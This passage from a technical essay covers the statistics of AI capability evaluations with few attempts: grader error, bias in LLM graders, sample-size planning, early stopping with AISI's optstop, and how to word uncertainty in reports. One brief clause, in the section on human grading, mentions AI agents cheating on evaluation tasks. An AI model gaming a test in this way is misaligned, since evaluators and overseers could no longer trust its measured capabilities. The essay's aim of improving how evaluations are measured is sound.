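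Adding tasks can't close this gap, because it averages out the effect of which tasks were chosen but not how well a model suits a particular scaffold. If this fit varies as much as the models' average abilities do, the reliability of a test with two scaffolds can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks it has. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues examined, infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

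Their analysis treats scaffolds as random draws from those in current use, so a given scaffold may help or hurt. But an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will mainly underestimate it. Widening the interval around the same estimate is not enough to correct this, and trying a better scaffold is usually more useful.

Grading errors also survive any number of attempts. If a grader wrongly passes a share f of failures and wrongly fails a share g of successes, the observed success rate approaches

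θ(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f

If a system's true success rate is 2%, a grader that wrongly passes 5% of failures (f) and wrongly fails 10% of successes (g) raises the expected pass rate to 6.7%. The posterior then settles on a rate more than three times the true one. Estimates of low success rates are especially vulnerable to this error because most attempts are failures, which the grader could wrongly pass.

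Language models now do much of the grading, and their scores can mislead even when they agree well with human graders. In simulations, Arawjo tested how often biased AI graders create an apparent difference between systems that are equally good. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest for most measures of agreement at values of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". It returned to normal only above 0.99. A plausible reason is that a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. With pass/fail scores, better agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

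Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random subset, estimate the AI grader's bias from it and correct the results, including their error bars. The software requires at least 15 human grades, but in a test of ten attempts, people can grade all of them. Human grading still leaves disagreements over what should count as a success, such as how METR should treat cheating.

Finally, the tasks may not represent the capability that the evaluator cares about. Mixing benchmarks helps somewhat. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, but they caution that results that carry over to similar benchmark tasks may still not carry over to real uses. A hierarchical model has the same limit because it estimates the variation between tasks only from the tasks in the test.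 If no simulated network in a cyber evaluation has active defenders, the results can't show how much defenders would lower the success rate. The evaluator has to add networks with active defenders to the test or restrict the claim to networks without them.

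## Choosing the number of attempts and wording the report

An evaluator planning a test usually sets the largest error acceptable for the decision, then calculates how many attempts are needed to stay within it. For a success rate, the MMSE formula gives that number directly. The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound gives a smaller number, and a test with fewer attempts than that can't meet the error limit.

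### Sample sizes from the bound and from the MMSE

Take a Beta(3, 3) prior and a target of 0.05 for the typical error, the square root of the MSE. The MSE must then be 0.0025:

bound: 1/(5n + 40) = 0.0025, so n = 72

MMSE: 3/[14(n + 6)] = 0.0025, so n = 79.7

The evaluator needs 80 attempts. Someone who relied on the bound and ran 72 would have a typical error of 0.052, which hardly matters.

With a Beta(3, 30) prior and a target error of 0.03, the same steps give 5 attempts from the bound and 57 from the MMSE. Five attempts are far too few, since they lower the typical error only from 0.049, its value under the prior alone, to 0.046.

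| Prior | Target error | Attempts from the bound | Attempts from the MMSE | Attempts that meet the target for every count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 3) | 0.05 | 72 | 80 | 93 |
| Beta(3, 30) | 0.03 | 5 | 57 | 244 |

The last column is for an evaluator who wants the posterior standard deviation to stay within the target whatever the result. With the Beta(3, 30) prior this takes 244 attempts, because the system might succeed about half the time. The prior makes that very unlikely, so it seems reasonable to plan for 57 and extend the test if the count is surprising.

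Fifty-seven attempts is a lot for frontier testing, but feasible. At the median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest cyber range, model usage would total roughly $9,600.

Doubt about the prior raises the number. Suppose the evaluator gives Beta(3, 30) a probability of 0.9 and a uniform prior the remaining 0.1. If someone revealed which of the two was right, the typical error could only fall, so the MMSE is at least

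0.9 × 0.0802/(n + 33) + 0.1 × 1/[6(n + 2)]

This drops below 0.0009 only at 74 attempts. The true requirement is higher still, since nobody will reveal which prior is right.

Comparing two systems takes more attempts than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.3 and 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.3² = 39

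attempts with each system. Ten attempts each, the number AISI used for its two Mythos Preview checkpoints, would often miss a doubling of the success rate.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives much lower requirements because each of its runs covers a whole benchmark, and the benchmark score varies by only about 1.5 percentage points from one run to the next. Detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. For a single task with a success rate near one half, detecting a two-point improvement would take almost 10,000 attempts.

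### More tasks or more attempts

When the target is the success rate on a wider category of tasks, the evaluator also has to decide how to divide the attempts between tasks. One approach is to start with a pilot that runs each task many times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* uses up to 40 runs of each task instance, draws smaller random subsets of them, and recomputes the pass rate and its uncertainty at each subset size. The results show the number of runs per task beyond which only adding tasks reduces the error much.

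Suppose the average success rate is 0.3 and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. With 20 tasks, the standard error is 0.102 for one attempt at each task, 0.079 for five and 0.073 for forty. Going from five to forty adds 700 attempts but reduces the standard error by only 0.006. One attempt at each of 100 different tasks, the same total as five attempts at each of 20, would give a standard error of 0.046.

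Ten attempts at one task are too few to estimate some quantities accurately, whatever the method. For example, readers may want to know how likely a system is to succeed 60 times in a row. If it succeeds in all ten attempts, the raw success rate gives an estimate of 100%. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the success probability θ is Beta(11, 1), and the mean of θ⁶⁰ is 11/71, or about 15%. The estimates differ so much because raising θ to the 60th power magnifies small errors in θ.

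Results from other tasks help here. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models the distribution of success rates across tasks as a mixture of Beta distributions, then derives the chance of a long run of successes. With ten attempts per task and runs of 60, this reduced the average error from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points. On two of its datasets, the raw rates did better when the run length did not exceed the number of attempts, so the method is mainly useful for extrapolating to longer runs.

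### Simulating the expected posterior variance

When every task has its own success rate, the short formula for the MMSE no longer applies, and there are usually too many possible results to list. A simulation then gives the MMSE:

1. Draw a true value from the prior. If there are several unknowns, draw them all.
2. Simulate the results of the planned test for a system with that value.
3. Compute the posterior variance from the simulated results, as if the true value were unknown.
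4. Repeat many times and average the variances.

Estimating the MMSE by simulation takes few repetitions. With a Beta(3, 3) prior and ten attempts, the posterior variance differs by only about 11% from one simulated test to the next, so 1,000 repetitions estimate the MMSE with a standard error of 0.4%.

The evaluator could instead average the squared distance between the posterior mean and the true value from step 1. That average approaches the same number but needs more than a hundred times as many repetitions for equal precision. It is still a useful check on the code, because the two averages should agree apart from simulation noise. The evaluator can also use it to test the effect of a wrong prior, by drawing true values from one distribution, analysing the results with another, and measuring how far the real error exceeds the stated one.

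### Where the bound is still useful

An evaluator can easily simulate one design, but not every possible selection of 20 questions from a bank of 500. The bound helps because Fisher information adds up across questions. The evaluator averages each question's information over the prior once, and can then calculate the bound for any selection from the sum of its questions' averages.

The same calculation can show that a question bank is too small. With a standard normal prior on ability, a typical error of 0.3 requires total information of 1/0.09 = 11.1. The prior provides 1, so the questions must provide the other 10.1. A question with a discrimination of 1 provides at most 0.207 on average, whatever its difficulty, so the test needs at least 49 of them. If the bank has only 40 such questions, the evaluator can reject the plan without running a simulation.

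A design that passes this screen may still fail, as every test from 5 to 56 attempts does in the Beta(3, 30) example. Since the bound can also rank designs in the wrong order, the evaluator should simulate the most promising ones before choosing.

The bound's other use is checking code, since a simulated MMSE below a valid bound means something is wrong. Suppose a bug counts every attempt twice when updating a Beta(3, 3) prior. For ten attempts, the program would report an average posterior variance of 0.0080, and the evaluator would notice that this is below the bound of 0.0111. With a Beta(3, 30) prior, the same bug gives 0.0015, but the bound is 0.0008, which is too loose to expose the mistake. The comparison with squared errors would expose it in both cases.

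### Stopping when the posterior is narrow enough

Fixed plans waste attempts when the early results are already clear. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a program from AISI that monitors posteriors during an evaluation and ends parts of it early. Optstop computes 97% credible intervals for the success rate on each item and for the average over a group of items, usually the items in one task for one model. Each interval contains 97% of the posterior probability.

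Testing on an item or a group stops when its interval is narrower than a chosen width. A second rule ends testing on a group when its interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wider than the target. A report should therefore state which rule ended the test.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings that combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each plan had ten attempts at each of about 200 items, or about 2,000 trials, and a target width of 0.05. The program ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so the early and full estimates came from the same data.

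| Scores | Trials saved | Average shift in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Ordered grades | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 0.011 |

The largest shift in any setting was 0.022. This is a good result for an evaluator who would otherwise have run all 2,000 trials. But the shift is the distance from the full run's estimate, not from the true success rate. Pilditch also notes that leaner designs would save less.

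In a separate simulation with known true values, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. The shortfall probably arises mostly from a difference in targets, though Pilditch attributes it to small samples and varied items. The program computes an interval for the average success rate on the items in the test, while the simulation compared it with the average for the population those items came from. With the simulation's settings, differences between items add as much variance as the noise from ten attempts at each. An interval that includes only the noise is too narrow by a factor of √2, so a nominal 94% interval would contain the population average 82% of the time. Evaluators who use optstop to make claims about a wider category should therefore widen its intervals.

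Stopping at a fixed precision also favors extreme results. With a uniform prior and a target standard deviation of 0.08, a test of a single task ends if the first ten attempts fail, but can take 37 attempts if successes and failures are balanced. If a weak system would have first succeeded on the eleventh attempt, the test records no successes.

To protect against this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is very low. In a test on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without this safeguard stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, while with it the program continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. The default threshold is now 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not activate the safeguard.

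Bayesian statisticians defend such rules with the stopping rule principle. Suppose one evaluator planned ten attempts and saw three successes, while another planned to stop at the third success, which came on the tenth attempt. The probability of the data is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷ in both cases, so a uniform prior gives both evaluators the same Beta(4, 8) posterior. The principle requires a prior fixed in advance. As Pilditch acknowledges, the prior that optstop uses for individual items depends on the data, so the principle covers only its group-level decisions. Even for those decisions, the stated error is right only on average over the prior, so an unsuitable prior can make the program stop too soon.

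None of this shortens a test of only ten attempts. Even ten failures in a row leave a 97% interval about 0.27 wide under a uniform prior. In Pilditch's trials, reaching a loose target of 0.2 took 24 attempts on one benchmark and 63 on another.

### What guidance asks for

Official guidance now recommends reporting uncertainty but leaves the choice of measure to evaluators. The broadest document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It recommends standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, several trials per item and, where possible, a power analysis to set the number of items. Tests of AI agents are formally outside its scope, although the network expects many of the practices to apply to them too.

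The network also recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another. It suggests putting 20–30% of the items in the second set as a starting point, but cautions that this is only a rule of thumb. For a benchmark of 50 tasks, that leaves 10 to 15 for the reported estimate. With one attempt per task and a uniform prior, the typical error is 0.118 with ten tasks, compared with 0.057 with all 50. Separating the sets is still worthwhile, because an evaluator who tunes prompts on the scored tasks can inflate the estimate by an unknown amount.

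NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, the draft identifies two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items, and treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, since two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. They use five runs per task themselves, which can expose gross inconsistency but can't establish high reliability on one task. With a uniform prior, five successes in five runs still leave a 5% chance that the success rate is below 0.61.

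In NIST's separate report on statistical models, Keller and colleagues go further by asking evaluators to define the kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind the error. In their comparison of models on a science benchmark, some pairs may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. An appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the international network's guidance notes. Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also recognize that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the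 art. National institutes now jointly recommend intervals, so a company would find it hard to defend a success rate from ten attempts, reported without an interval, as state of the art.

### What reports print

Practice lags behind this guidance, sometimes within one organization. Luettgau and colleagues at AISI designed HiBayES partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But AISI gave no interval when it announced that a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had solved a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's earlier post also gives a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, averaged over five runs, without an interval. Both posts predate the international guidance.

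The worst-to-best bands in AISI's charts are also hard to interpret where the number of runs changes. For three of the models, the number of runs drops from 15 to 5 at ten million tokens. If scores are roughly normal, this drop would make the band about a third narrower even if the model were no more consistent.

AISI does better with its trend estimates. It calculated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months, then repeated the calculation leaving out one model at a time, which gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows readers how much the conclusion depends on any single model. A report on a ten-attempt test could similarly repeat its estimate with different priors and give the range of results.

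*WingBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents search for better wing designs, shows that an honest statement of uncertainty can be short. It used ten runs for each combination of method and task, and it warns that even ten valid designs in ten runs give an exact 95% interval of about 0.69 to 1 for the probability of a valid design.

AI companies publish many of their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These cards have no widely used standard for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities. The most useful minimum would be the number of attempts and successes for each task. A reader can use these to compute a posterior from any prior, which a percentage alone doesn't allow because it could come from 10 attempts or 1,000.

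### Which error to quote

One reason to quote the bound is the reason given earlier for quoting any figure fixed in advance. The bound also holds for every estimator, so it seems attractive when evaluators have invented a scoring method with no standard formula for its error.

But the MMSE has the same advantages, and an estimator can achieve it. Readers will also treat any number after a plus-or-minus sign as the error of the estimate. With a Beta(3, 30) prior and three successes in ten attempts, "0.14 ± 0.03" would be the posterior mean with the square root of the bound. Someone who read this as a normal distribution would put the probability of a success rate above 20% at about 2%, when it is 13% under the posterior.

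The posterior interval gives the range where the success rate could plausibly lie given the results, which is what readers usually want to know. It depends on the prior and can be too narrow after an unlucky test, but these problems don't justify quoting the bound instead, since the bound depends on the same prior. It is better to report the counts and show the intervals that other reasonable priors would give.

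Quoting both the bound and the posterior standard deviation, with labels, is more transparent and lets readers compare the plan with the outcome, but it can also confuse them. With a Beta(3, 3) prior and ten failures in ten attempts, the report would give a "lower bound" of 0.105 on the typical error and a posterior standard deviation of 0.095. Both numbers are correct, but most readers would suspect a mistake because the standard deviation is below the bound.

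The posterior interval therefore belongs with the results, and the MMSE with the description of the test's design. The bound is worth including only if the evaluator used it to plan the test, and then only in the design section, labelled as a lower limit on the mean squared error.

### A statement for three successes in ten attempts

Before the results come in, the evaluator should fix the main prior, any decision threshold, and the rule for ending the test. A uniform prior is a sensible default for a task with no relevant earlier results. Two decimal places are enough when the standard deviation is 0.13. An interval is better than a plus-or-minus figure because the posterior is skewed.

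The wording about dependence has to match the design. The statement below is for ten attempts at one task. If the attempts covered five tasks, two at each, with a correlation of 0.5 within tasks, they would give about as much information as 10/1.5 = 6.7 independent attempts. The estimate for the wider category would then be roughly 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

A report on a hypothetical system could read:

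> The system completed the task in 3 of 10 attempts, counting every attempt we started. Each attempt had the same tools and token limit and began from a fresh copy of the environment. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior for the success rate is Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.11 and 0.61, and an 84% probability of exceeding our threshold of 0.20. The posterior mean is 0.32 with a Jeffreys prior and 0.38 with a Beta(3, 3) prior. A Beta(3, 30) prior, which assumes that success is rare, lowers the mean to 0.14 and the probability of exceeding the threshold to 13%. These figures assume that the ten attempts were independent. They apply only to this task and set-up, and do not include uncertainty about other tasks or about better tools and prompts. Before the test, the expected typical error was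 0.118, the square root of the minimum mean squared error under the uniform prior. [Optional: The Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound, calculated on the log-odds scale, also gives 0.118. It is a lower limit on the typical error averaged over all success rates and possible results, not the error of the estimate above.]
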